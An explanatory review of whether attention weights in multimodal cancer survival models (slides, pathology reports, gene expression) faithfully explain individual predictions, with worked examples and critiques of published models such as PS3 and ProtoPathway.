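# Attention weights as explanations of multimodal cancer survival predictions

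## What do multimodal survival models take in, and what is an attention weight?

Multimodal cancer survival models use machine learning to estimate a patient's prognosis from several kinds of medical data, called modalities. The common modalities are the whole-slide image (a digital scan of a stained section of the tumour), the pathology report (the pathologist's written account of the specimen, often with tumour type, grade and stage), gene expression (how active each gene is in the tumour) and clinical variables such as age. Researchers train and test most of these models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of patient data. Many of the models use attention, a calculation that gives each input a weight, and their developers often present the weights as the reason for the model's prediction about a patient.

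In an invented example, a surgeon has removed a patient's kidney tumour, and the hospital has a slide, a two-page report and a gene-expression profile. The model returns a risk score, which is higher when the predicted survival is shorter, and hers is well above average. The software also shows a bar chart of attention, with 66.5% for the image, 24.5% for the report and 9% for the genes. Her oncologist will probably conclude that the tissue image accounts for most of the bad prognosis, and may go back to the slide to look for the cause. The model did compute those percentages, but whether they measure how much each modality changed her risk score depends on where in the model the weights sit and what happens to them afterwards.

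### Survival times and risk scores

Some patients in a survival study are still alive when it closes, and others withdraw or lose contact with the clinic. Statisticians call these patients censored: they lived at least until their last contact, but what happened to them afterwards is unknown. A model's training label for each patient therefore has two parts, a time and a marker for whether that time is the patient's death or last contact. Censoring is common. *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) analysed breast cancer data in which 812 of 1,937 patients were censored.

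The Cox proportional hazards model is the classical tool for such data. A hazard is the chance of dying in the next stretch of time for someone who has survived so far, and the Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the patient's data. Training compares patients with one another, so the computer must hold several patients' data at once. This takes a lot of memory when one slide yields thousands of image pieces. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, give this as their reason for using a discrete-time model instead, which can learn from one patient at a time.

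The discrete-time model divides follow-up into a few intervals, usually four. A common choice puts the boundaries at the quartiles of survival time among the patients who died. For each interval $k$ the network outputs a hazard $h_k$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a patient who is alive at the start of the interval dies during it. The probability of surviving through interval $k$ is the product of the chances of surviving each interval up to that point, and the risk score is minus the sum of these survival probabilities:

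$$S_k = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_k), \qquad r = -(S_1+S_2+S_3+S_4).$$

If the four hazards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the survival probabilities are 0.90, 0.72, 0.50 and 0.30, and the risk score is about −2.4. With hazards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the survival probabilities fall to 0.70, 0.42, 0.21 and 0.105, and the score rises to about −1.4. The negative sign only ensures that a higher score means a worse prognosis.

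The sum of the survival probabilities is the expected number of intervals, out of four, that the patient survives in full under the model. Sierra and colleagues recommend the continuous-time version of this score, which is the negative of the area under the survival curve up to a fixed horizon, partly because it stays finite where some alternatives do not. In the discrete version, the intervals can differ in length, so a score of −2.4 cannot be converted directly into months.

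Training also uses censored patients, who were still alive at last contact. If a patient died in the third interval, training raises the predicted probability of surviving the first two intervals and the predicted hazard in the third. If a patient was censored in the third interval, training raises only the predicted probability of surviving through that interval.

### Measuring accuracy with the C-index

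The usual measure of accuracy for these models is the concordance index (C-index), the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order. A pair is comparable only if it is certain which patient died first. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An example with three patients shows how the C-index is calculated. Ana died at 10 months and Ben at 30. Cara was alive at 20 months, when the clinic lost contact with her. The model gives Ana a risk score of −1.4, Ben −2.4 and Cara −1.2. It ranks Ana and Ben correctly, because Ana died first and has the higher score. Ana and Cara can also be compared, because Cara was still alive ten months after Ana died, but the model ranks them incorrectly by giving Cara the higher score. Ben and Cara can't be compared, because Cara may have died before or after Ben. The model ranks one of the two comparable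 pairs correctly, so the C-index is 0.5. If Cara's score had been −1.5, both pairs would have been ranked correctly and the C-index would have been 1.

The C-index depends only on the order of patients' risk scores. If Ana's score moved from −1.4 to −1.3, her predicted survival would be a little shorter, but the C-index would stay the same. A modality can therefore shift a patient's predicted risk without changing the C-index, the measure that most papers report.

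Small differences in C-index also deserve suspicion. *Multimodal Prototyping for cancer survival prediction*, a 2024 paper on a TCGA model, notes that the measure becomes too high as censoring increases. Sierra and colleagues computed it for five survival models with several standard software packages and found that their ranking changed with the implementation. One model, DeepHit, consistently ranked at the top under one definition of concordance and at the bottom under the others.

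### Turning tissue, text and genes into numbers

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so every modality must be converted into vectors. *PS3* (Raza, Azam and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in the same three modalities as in the kidney patient's case, and its steps are fairly representative.

A whole-slide image has billions of pixels, too many to process at once, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small square patches. In the experiments of Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, a patch is 256 pixels wide, about an eighth of a millimetre of tissue, and a slide often has more than 10,000 of them. Each patch goes through an image encoder, a network that other researchers have already trained on a very large collection of slides (3.1 million for one of the encoders in that study). The encoder outputs one vector per patch and is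 "frozen", meaning that survival training doesn't change it. Explanations of the survival model normally assign a number to each patch, without identifying which cells inside it mattered.

Raza and colleagues likewise split the report's text into segments and pass each one through a frozen text encoder, which returns a vector per segment. Gene expression data consists of thousands of separate values, with no indication of which genes work together. The researchers therefore group the genes into 50 published "Hallmark" pathways, sets of genes that take part in the same cellular process. For each pathway, a small network turns the values of the member genes into a vector of standard length. The 50 pathways cover about 4,000 genes. Genes outside them never enter the model, so no explanation of the model can include them.

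Clinical variables need the least preprocessing. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) convert categories such as cancer type into short learned vectors and include age as a number (*Pancancer survival prediction using a deep learning architecture with multimodal representation*).

A patient has thousands of patches but only one survival time. Learning from a label for a whole collection, without labels for its members, is called multiple instance learning. The collection is a "bag" and its members are "instances". *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) starts from the original version of the problem, in which each instance has a hidden yes-or-no label and the bag is positive if at least one instance is. Tumour detection fits this version well, because a slide contains cancer if any patch does, and a pathologist can check the highlighted patches against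 the tissue. Survival prediction is a poor fit because a patch has no survival time of its own, which also means there are no correct patch labels to check the highlighted patches against. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues drop the original assumption and allow the outcome to depend on the patches in any way.

The modalities also differ in size, with perhaps 10,000 patch vectors against 50 pathways and a handful of report segments. Raza and colleagues worried that the image would dominate the other inputs, so they condensed the slide into a small set of "prototypes", each summarizing one recurring tissue pattern. They also kept only the report segments that scored highest in a preliminary round of attention.

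### Where the modalities meet

Fusion is the step at which a model combines its modalities. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* distinguishes three types by when this happens. In early fusion, the model joins the raw inputs, or features extracted separately from each modality, into one vector before making any prediction. Intermediate fusion lets the modalities interact inside the network, for example through cross-attention, in which one modality determines how much weight each part of another receives. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines only their predictions.

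*PROFUSEme* (2025), a model of prostate cancer recurrence, has an intermediate and a late version. The intermediate version turns pathology, radiology and clinical data into one vector each, passes the three together through a four-layer attention network and outputs a single risk. The late version computes a separate risk for each modality and takes the median. A clinician could compare those three risks to see which modality gave the worst prognosis. The intermediate version has no separate risks to compare, which is a large part of why people turn to attention weights.

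Researchers use these labels inconsistently. *Trimodal Deep Learning for Glioma Survival Prediction* (2026) calls joining separately extracted feature vectors early fusion, while *Prototype-driven fusion of pathology and spatial transcriptomics for interpretable survival prediction* (2026) calls it late fusion. Raza and colleagues count cross-attention between image and gene vectors as early fusion, and their examples include MCAT, a well-known survival model. Under the definitions in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, cross-attention is intermediate fusion. Readers therefore have to check a model's architecture to know what its attention weights refer to.

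A model does not necessarily benefit from every modality it takes in. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, Hu, Tripodi and colleagues (2026) compared fused models with single-modality ones on breast and lung cancer classification tasks. Fusion helped on some tasks, but a model with gene data alone had the highest accuracy in predicting the number of mutations in lung tumours. Fan and colleagues' survival model could take in four modalities and did best with two of them, clinical data and gene expression.

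### The attention weight

Once a model has a set of vectors, it needs some way to condense them into one. It could take the plain average, but then a patch of healthy fat would count as much as a patch of aggressive tumour. Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which the network itself computes the weights. The calculation has three steps. A small network gives each input vector $h_i$ a score $s_i$. A function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The model then averages the vectors with those weights:

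$$s_i = w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i a_i h_i.$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight of input $i$, and $z$ is the combined vector that goes on to the rest of the network. Training adjusts the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$, along with the model's other parameters, to improve the survival predictions. The training data don't include correct values for the attention weights.

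The kidney patient's bar chart comes from this formula. If the scores are 2 for the image, 1 for the report and 0 for the genes, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Suppose each modality has a vector of two numbers: (1, 0) for the image, (0, 2) for the report and (3, 1) for the genes. The first entry of the combined vector is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 3 = 0.935, and the second is 0.665 × 0 + 0.245 × 2 + 0.090 × 1 = 0.580. Later layers turn this vector into hazards, which give the risk score. An attention weight is defined only as an input's share in an average computed partway through the model.

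Some properties of the weights follow from the arithmetic. They depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. They also depend on which other inputs are present. Removing the genes while keeping the other two scores the same raises the image's weight from 0.665 to 0.731, even though the image hasn't changed. No input can get a weight of exactly zero, so even a useless modality will have a bar in the chart. And because all weights are positive, they don't show whether an input raised or lowered the predicted risk, a limitation that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues stress.

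Papers on survival models use the phrase "attention weight" for quantities at three different levels.

Attention weights were originally used on patches of a slide. Each patch gets a weight, the weights sum to 1, and colouring the slide by weight produces an attention heatmap. Ilse and colleagues hoped that the weights would identify the decisive instances, which here are patches, and wrote that high weights would "ideally" fall on positive instances. They described attention as a proxy for a score on each instance. Their claim concerned yes-or-no problems such as detecting cancer, and later researchers began using attention weights the same way in survival prediction.

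In cross-attention, the weights connect pairs of inputs. Raza and colleagues compute a score for every pair among the report segments, tissue prototypes and gene pathways, both within and across modalities, and arrange the scores in a table. A softmax then makes the weights in each row sum to 1. One row might hold the weights that a particular pathway assigns to all the other inputs. The table has no single number for the image as a whole. Getting one requires summing or averaging many cells, and the choice affects the result. If a model has 50 pathways, 20 tissue prototypes and 10 report segments and gives every input the same weight, summing gives the genes 62.5% of the attention, while averaging gives all three modalities equal shares.

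Other models apply attention to whole modalities, each represented by one vector. This is the simplest way to get a bar chart like the kidney patient's, though a model can produce more than one weight per modality. Fan and colleagues describe their weights as "reflecting the importance of each modality", but their model computes a separate set of weights for each of the 128 entries in the modality vectors. With four modalities, that makes 512 weights per patient, so a chart with four bars would again have to show averages.

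### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two ways an explanation of a prediction can be good. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. The paper is about language software, but the distinction also applies to other kinds of models.

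Suppose that one hospital in the training data treated unusually sick patients, and that its technicians marked their slides with blue ink. The model has learned to associate the ink with high risk, and it gives the kidney patient a high risk score because there is blue ink at the edge of her slide. A heatmap that highlights a region of high-grade tumour would look sensible to a pathologist, but it would be wrong about the model, since the tumour region had no effect on the score. A heatmap that highlights the ink would be accurate, and only this one could show anyone that the prediction is worthless, but the pathologist would probably dismiss it as a glitch. This example is invented, but Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues cite a series of studies in which pathology models were prone to rely on artefacts, staining differences or patient demographics instead of biology.

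Asking experts whether a heatmap looks right therefore measures its plausibility and cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending. An oncologist who relies on a model to choose a treatment is in much the same position.

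Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that attention weights need testing as explanations, even though the weights are part of the model's own calculation and not added afterwards. They treat "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs testing like any other, and cite attention as their example. Sources closer to clinical practice give similar cautions. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns against treating attention maps on their own as causal or clinically valid explanations, and Lun (2026), in *Application of deep learning in prognostic prediction of non-small cell lung cancer*, advises care in interpreting the attention weights of models that use gene data.

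Testing whether an explanation is faithful means changing the model or its input and measuring the effect on the output. For example, one can delete the patches that a heatmap ranks highest and check whether the risk score changes more than it does when the lowest-ranked patches are deleted. Such tests usually can't give a simple pass or fail, because any explanation short of the full calculation leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may be high for one model or group of patients and low for another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, points out that every such test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the tests' conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

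## How are attention weights presented as an explanation of one patient's prediction?

Lun makes the claim most plainly, in a July 2026 review of lung cancer prognosis. Lun writes that when a multimodal model weights CT scans, pathology and genomics by attention, the weights indicate which kind of data "may be more decisive" for a particular patient's prognosis. Lun is firmer about slides, writing that attention heatmaps directly indicate which regions of tissue are important for the prediction. If that is right, the kidney patient's oncologist can trust the 66.5% bar as it stands and re-examine the slide. Lun also concedes that researchers have largely not validated the explanations in this field with rigorous measurements.

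Papers that introduce new models also present attention weights as an explanation of one patient's prediction. Some of these models compute one weight per modality, and others compute one for every pair of inputs. The published chart may show an average, a ranking or a standard deviation of those weights.

### How PS3 computes its weights

PS3, the three-modality model by Raza and colleagues, uses attention twice, once to shorten the report and once to combine everything.

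The report comes first. For each segment, the model computes attention weights over all the segments of the same report, so a report with $m$ segments yields a table of $m \times m$ weights in which every row sums to 1. The importance score of segment $j$ is the average of its column:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_{ij}.$$

Suppose a report has three segments: the diagnosis, the lymph node findings and a note on how the laboratory handled the specimen. If the three rows of attention weights are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the column averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model that kept two segments would drop the handling note. PS3 keeps as many segments as the average training report contains, so reports with more segments than average lose text.

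According to Raza and colleagues, segments on tumour size or pathology findings typically get higher scores. However, the model keeps the output of the attention step, in which each segment's vector has become a weighted mix of all the segments. In the example, the vector labelled "diagnosis" takes 50% of its weight from the diagnosis, 40% from the lymph nodes and 10% from the handling note. Any later chart of attention on "the diagnosis segment" therefore shows attention on that mixture.

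A clustering method sorts the slide's patches into 16 prototypes, and a patch can belong partly to several. Each prototype's vector records its share of the slide, its average appearance and how much its patches vary. The weight on the tumour prototype may therefore depend on how much tumour there is as well as on what it looks like. The model takes the genes as input grouped into the 50 Hallmark pathways.

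Fusion uses the table of pairwise weights described earlier. Learned matrices turn each input's vector into three new vectors, known as its query, key and value. The weight of input $j$ in the row of input $i$ depends on how well $i$'s query matches $j$'s key, and the output for $i$ is the weighted sum of all the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^{\top}k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j,$$

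where $d$ is the length of the vectors. When $a_{ij}$ is large, researchers say that input $i$ "attends to" input $j$. The relation has a direction. A pathway's weight on the tumour prototype and the tumour prototype's weight on that pathway are separate numbers, and one can be large while the other is small.

Raza and colleagues divide the table into nine blocks, one for each ordered pair of modalities, such as pathways to pathways, pathways to slide and pathways to report. Each row spans three blocks and the softmax is applied across the whole row, so a pathway's weights on other pathways, tissue and text together add up to 1. With ten report segments, there would be 76 inputs and 5,776 weights for a single patient.

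After fusion the attention weights play no further part. A small network processes each fused vector, the model averages the results within each modality, and a linear layer turns the three averages into the risk score:

$$r = w_p^{\top}\bar z_p + w_h^{\top}\bar z_h + w_t^{\top}\bar z_t + b.$$

The subscripts stand for pathways, histology (the slide) and text (the report), and the coefficients $w$ and $b$ are the same for every patient. The score is exactly the sum of a pathway term, a slide term, a report term and a constant. Someone could print those three terms for each patient, although each modality's average contains information from the other two. Raza and colleagues explain the model with the attention table instead.

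### The attention figure for one colorectal patient

The figure in PS3's supplement is about one TCGA patient with colorectal cancer, the cancer type on which the model reached its highest C-index (0.826). In half of the figure, Raza and colleagues show the slide's tissue, a map of the prototypes, sample patches and each prototype's share of the slide. A pathologist labelled the main prototypes: 15 is tumour, 11 is the connective tissue around the tumour, 0 is normal glands, 14 is fat, and others are muscle or fibrous tissue. The tumour prototype is the most common on this slide.

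The other half ranks attention weights. One panel lists the ten pathways that the tumour prototype attends to most, and another lists the ten that the report attends to most. Two more panels show the six highest-ranking prototypes, one for the report and one for MYC Targets V1, a set of genes regulated by the MYC protein. Three pathways rank highly for both the tumour prototype and the report: MYC Targets V1, TNFA signalling via NF-κB, and inflammatory response. Raza and colleagues cite earlier research linking these pathways to prognosis. They also note that the tumour prototype ranks highly for both MYC Targets V1 and the report, and conclude that there is "strong bidirectional cross attention between the three modalities".

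That conclusion is about links between inputs. None of the panels shows the patient's risk score or whether MYC Targets V1 raised or lowered it. A ranking within one block also doesn't show the block's total weight. The chart of the tumour prototype's top ten pathways would look the same even if the prototype gave 95% of its weight to other tissue prototypes and the report.

Ranking pathways for a report takes one more step, because each of the report's several segments has its own row of weights. Raza and colleagues had to reduce these to one number per pathway. They used the standard deviation across segments rather than the average, because it picks out pathways that get strong attention from a few segments and little from the rest. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a report has ten segments, and pathway A gets a weight of 0.02 from each, while pathway B gets 0.10 from one segment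 and 0.005 from each of the other nine. A ranks first by the average (0.020 against 0.0145), but B ranks first by the standard deviation (about 0.029 against zero). Even a pathway that got heavy attention from the whole report would be missing from the chart if every segment gave it the same weight.

Using the standard deviation is reasonable because an average can hide a single informative sentence. But PS3 then averages the report's fused vectors, so the average weight is closer than the standard deviation to what reaches the risk score.

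Raza and colleagues' second display covers all 269 colorectal patients. They split the patients at the median predicted risk, took the segment of each report with the highest attention, again averaged over the 16 tissue prototypes, and made word clouds of its two-word phrases. The low-risk cloud contains "margins negative" and "well differentiated", and the high-risk cloud contains "poorly differentiated" and "serosal involvement" (the tumour has reached the outer lining of the bowel). The phrases fit what pathologists know about prognosis. But they would fit just as well if the risk score came entirely from the genes, as long as it rose with the stage of the disease, because reports on advanced cancers contain such phrases anyway. Clouds made from the segments with the least attention would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include any.

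### Cross-attention figures from MCAT to ProtoPathway

Figures that link genes to tissue in this way go back to MCAT, from 2021, according to *ProtoPathway* (Gallagher-Syed, Pitzalis and colleagues, 2026). MCAT sorts genes into six broad functional families and computes attention between each family and each patch, so one heatmap of the slide can be drawn per family. SurvPath, from 2024, replaced the six families with individual biological pathways, so a figure could name a particular process in the cell. In both models, the tissue side of the attention table was still made up of single patches. Gallagher-Syed and colleagues object that such a table has no stable meaning from patient to patient, because patch 4,017 on one slide is unrelated to patch 4,017 on another.

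The 2024 model in *Multimodal Prototyping for cancer survival prediction* grouped image patches into prototypes, and PS3 added the pathology report as an input. ProtoPathway learns its prototypes during survival training, so they can adapt to whatever predicts survival. It covers 662 pathways with 4,574 genes. Each prototype's weights over the pathways sum to 1, so an even split would give each pathway about 0.15%.

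Gallagher-Syed and colleagues present this prototype-by-pathway table as "an interpretability output rather than an internal computation". They contrast it with methods that probe a finished model from outside, which they say are not guaranteed to reflect how the model behaves. But the table is also an internal computation, because the model uses it to produce one of three vectors that it joins before predicting risk. The other two vectors summarize the tissue alone and the genes alone, each with its own set of weights. A pathway in ProtoPathway therefore has a weight from every prototype and another in the gene summary, and a high value in the table does not show how the pathway affects the prediction through the gene summary. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for a test applies to this design too. Gallagher-Syed and colleagues describe their validation as a rank-based analysis of the patient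 population, stratified by cross-validation fold. From that description, the analysis seems to address whether the patterns recur across patients and training runs.

### One weight per modality

The closest real counterpart to the kidney patient's bar chart comes from a lung cancer model. In *Cross-modality Attention-based Multimodal Fusion for Non-small Cell Lung Cancer*, Deng, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) condensed a patient's slide into one vector and the gene expression into another, then combined them with Ilse and colleagues' formula. Each patient gets two weights, one for each vector, that sum to 1. The study used slides from 270 patients in a drug trial. The combined model reached a C-index of 0.659, compared with 0.577 for the slides alone and 0.589 for the genes alone.

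Deng and colleagues write that the attention scores "highlight the significance of each modality", but they report none of the scores. They say that gene expression contributed more, but they base this on the C-index of a different model that has no such weights.

Fan and colleagues' pan-cancer model combines clinical data, two kinds of gene activity data and copy number (how many copies of each gene the tumour carries), but uses no slides or reports. It passes each attention score through the tanh function, which keeps the score between −1 and 1, before applying the softmax. With four modalities, no weight can therefore fall below about 4% or rise above about 71%. About 9.7% of patients had no measurements of microRNA (small molecules that regulate genes), so the model received zeros instead. Those patients still have a microRNA weight of at least 4% in each of the 128 entries of the combined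 vector.

Fan and colleagues ran one experiment on the weights. They forced the weights to be equal in a version of the model that used clinical data and copy number, and the C-index fell from 0.755 to 0.740. So learning the weights helps the model rank patients, but the experiment can't show whether this is because the weights track each modality's importance or merely because the model has more parameters to adjust.

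Other models produce the weights with a gating network, a small network that sets the mix of several other networks' outputs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable multimodal PET/CT-EHR fusion via mixture-of-experts for prognostic stratification*, used one for 187 patients with mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. The inputs were PET scans (which show how much sugar the tissue takes up), CT scans and the text of the health record. The same three methods processed the PET and CT scans separately, and a language model processed the text, which makes seven "expert" groups. The seven gating weights sum to 1.

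Jiang and colleagues say that the weights quantify each group's contribution to a given decision and show what drives it "on a case-by-case basis", but their results are averages over all patients. PET and CT had similar weights in the model of overall survival, PET had more weight than CT in the model of progression, and the health record had a smaller share in both. Jiang and colleagues take this to match the clinical view that the extent of the disease is central to prognosis. However, six of the seven groups are imaging groups. If a modality's share is the sum of its groups' weights, a gating network that had learned nothing and split the weight evenly would also give 86% to imaging and 14% to the health record.

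Liu and Liang (2026), in *Deep learning-based cross-attention fusion of multimodal MRI for survival prediction*, show how much such weights vary between patients. They studied 386 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using three MRI sequences: a standard T1 scan, a T1 scan after an injection of contrast agent, and a T2 scan. Each sequence attends only to the other two. The T1 scan's two weights, for example, might be 0.6 on the contrast scan and 0.4 on T2. Liu and Liang show the average weights in a grid and their spread across all patients in box plots, with a line at 0.5 marking an even split.

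The contrast scan had the highest average weight. Liu and Liang connect this with the bright rim that contrast agent produces where the tumour has damaged the barrier between blood and brain. They suggest that the model may shift weight to T2 when a tumour doesn't take up contrast. The box plots show that the weights differ between patients, but testing this suggestion would require comparing the weights for tumours with and without contrast uptake.

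The grid also has no values on its diagonal, because no sequence attends to itself. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the contrast scan's own features count, and those features bypass the attention step through a direct connection to the next layer. Used alone, the three sequences predicted survival about equally well, with C-indices of 0.590, 0.594 and 0.595. Liu and Liang are the most careful about how their figure should be read. They call the attention-based interpretations exploratory and warn against reading them as causal evidence.

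### Heatmaps of two glioma patients

Papers usually show slide heatmaps for a pair of contrasting patients. *Anchor-driven Multi-modal Multi-scale Expert Selection for Survival Prediction* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a patient with glioblastoma who survived about 10 months with a patient who survived about 170 months with oligodendroglioma, a slower-growing brain tumour. It shows each patient's slide coloured by attention, with enlarged patches from the highest-attention regions at three magnifications. These regions are crowded with irregular cells in the glioblastoma, while in the oligodendroglioma they contain round nuclei with clear halos, which pathologists call a "fried-egg" appearance. The caption describes the coloured areas as the regions "contributing most to the prediction".

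The two tumours look different under a microscope, so a heatmap that only favoured tumour over normal tissue would have produced much the same figure. The model also takes several steps to get from a patch to the risk score. Attention first condenses the patches at each magnification into between 64 and 256 prototypes, a second round condenses those into 16 vectors, and the model then discards 12 of them. A patch can therefore have a high weight in the first round but feed mainly into vectors that the model discards. Zhou and colleagues themselves criticize attention maps in earlier multimodal models for often highlighting background noise.

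For the genes in the same figure, Zhou and colleagues instead used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up how the output responds as an input moves from a neutral value to its actual one. The sign of each score shows whether the gene raised or lowered the predicted risk. SPP1 raised it for the patient with glioblastoma, and the immune gene PRF1 lowered it for the other patient. The heatmap beside these scores shows attention weights, which have no sign.

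### The examples side by side

| Source | What the number is | What it sums to 1 over | What its authors conclude | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Weight between two inputs; for the report, its standard deviation across segments | All pathways, prototypes and report segments, for each input (the standard deviations have no fixed sum) | The three modalities attend strongly to one another | None reported for the figure |
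| Gallagher-Syed and colleagues | Weight of a pathway for a tissue prototype | 662 pathways, for each prototype | The table is itself an explanation | Rank-based analysis across patients and folds |
| Deng and colleagues | Weight of a modality | Slide and gene expression | The weights show each modality's significance | None reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Weight of a modality in one vector entry | Up to four modalities, for each of 128 entries | The weights reflect each modality's importance | None; compared accuracy with learned and equal weights |
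| Jiang and colleagues | Gating weight, averaged over patients | Seven expert groups | The weights quantify contributions to a decision | None for single patients; compared averages with the effect of removing modalities |
| Liu and Liang | Weight of one MRI sequence for another | The other two sequences | The model adjusts its emphasis to the patient; exploratory | None reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attention on a patch | Patches at one magnification, for each prototype | Coloured regions contributed most | None reported for the heatmaps |

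Lun's claim was about whole modalities and a specific patient. The four papers with weights for whole modalities present averages, a spread over patients or no values in their main results, and none of them works through one patient's modality weights. Several of the papers, including PS3, the glioma study, the lymphoma study and Liu and Liang's, do include figures of individual patients, but those figures cover parts of modalities, such as regions of a scan or single pathways. A bar chart of one patient's modality weights, which is what a clinician is most likely to see, therefore has the least published support among these examples.

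### The case for showing the weights

One reason researchers use attention weights as explanations is that the model already computes them to make its prediction, so displaying them takes no extra work. Other methods can take a lot of computation. SHAP, for example, scores an input by its average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other inputs, and Lun notes that calculating this exactly is infeasible for thousands of genes. The advantage of attention is much smaller for whole modalities. Three modalities have only eight combinations, including the empty one, so a computer can run the model on all of them in moments once someone has decided what to put in place of a missing modality.

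A second reason is that the model multiplies by the attention weights when it calculates a prediction, whereas an outside method might describe the model wrongly. In the simplest architectures, this guarantees that a modality with a small weight contributes little directly. Deng and colleagues, for example, scale every vector to values between 0 and 1 before combining them, so a modality with a weight of 0.01 can add at most 0.01 to any entry of the combined vector. A tiny weight in that model is therefore good evidence that the modality's content had little direct influence on the combined vector. The guarantee fails if the model has a second route to the output, as in ProtoPathway or Liu and Liang's model, or if the modalities exchange information before the weighting, as in the lymphoma model.

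The third reason is that high weights often fall on tissue that experts recognise as important. Jiang and colleagues report that their attention maps consistently emphasised tumour regions with high sugar uptake, the areas clinicians examine, and Liu and Liang found that their maps lined up with the tumour. Such agreement has some value, because bright areas on pen marks or empty background would have given the researchers cause to investigate before anyone used the model.

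Attention on the tumour is weaker evidence that the models learned what determines survival, because the researchers had often directed them to the tumour beforehand. Liu and Liang cropped each scan to a box around the tumour with a margin of about 10 millimetres, and trained the image networks to outline tumours before any survival training. In the lymphoma study, physicians outlined the tumours on the PET scans, and these outlines guided the extraction of image features. One would expect either model to attend to the tumour, whatever it later learned about survival.

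## Why can a modality's weight differ from its effect on the prediction?

How far a modality moves the risk score depends not only on its attention weight but also on what its vector contains and on what the rest of the network does with the weighted average. The role of the vector is easiest to see in a model with a single attention step and a linear output, which multiplies each entry of the combined vector by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If $v_i$ is the vector of modality $i$, $a_i$ its attention weight and $w$ the list of coefficients, the risk score is

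$$r = w^{\top}\sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad u_i = w^{\top}v_i.$$

The modality's projected value, $u_i$, is the risk score the patient would get if that modality had all the weight. The modality's contribution is $a_iu_i$, but a chart of attention weights shows only $a_i$.

### The kidney patient's risk score, taken apart

The kidney patient's weights were 0.665 for the image, 0.245 for the report and 0.090 for the genes. Suppose the projected values are 0.1, −1 and 6. The image then contributes 0.067, the report −0.245 and the genes 0.540, which gives a risk score of 0.36.

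The genes have the shortest bar in the chart but raise her predicted risk the most. The report lowers her predicted risk, perhaps because it describes a small tumour with clear margins. Attention weights can't show that a modality lowers the risk, because they are never negative. If her oncologist examines the slide to find the cause of the bad prognosis, he will be studying the modality that added only 0.067.

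These values are invented, and in a real model they might be closer together. Measurements on the language model BERT suggest that the vectors can differ enough in length to matter. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, analysed BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They measured the length of each vector after the model had multiplied it by its weight, so that a large weight on a tiny vector counts for little. BERT gives very large weights to the markers that separate passages, but the vectors of these markers are short. Across these markers, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so a word's weight was almost unrelated to the length of its vector. Training could produce the same pattern in a survival model, with most of the weight on a modality whose vector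 is close to zero.

An input with a long vector can also have no effect on the prediction. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out the exact mathematics of a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear output. They point out that if the output coefficients map an input's vector to zero, even a large attention weight on that input has no influence. In their sentiment example, attention weights ranked the word "popular" highest, but none of the other explanation methods they compared did.

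### What it means to remove a modality

A modality's contribution measures its effect relative to a value of zero. Many people would instead measure the effect by removing the modality, which requires deciding what happens to its weight. If the model runs without the image, the softmax divides all the weight between the report and the genes. The report's weight rises to 0.731 and the genes' weight to 0.269, and the risk score rises from 0.36 to 0.88. Without the report the score is 0.80, and without the genes it is −0.20.

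So by this measure the image lowers her risk by 0.52, although its contribution is slightly positive. Its own content hardly matters. It matters because it takes weight from the genes, whose contribution would triple from 0.54 to 1.61 if the image were gone. With the other scores unchanged, the effect of modality $i$ by deletion is

$$r - r_{\text{without } i} = \frac{a_i\,(u_i - r)}{1-a_i}.$$

The sign of a modality's effect depends on whether its projected value is above or below the patient's risk score. The image's value of 0.1 is below the risk score of 0.36, so including the image lowers the score.

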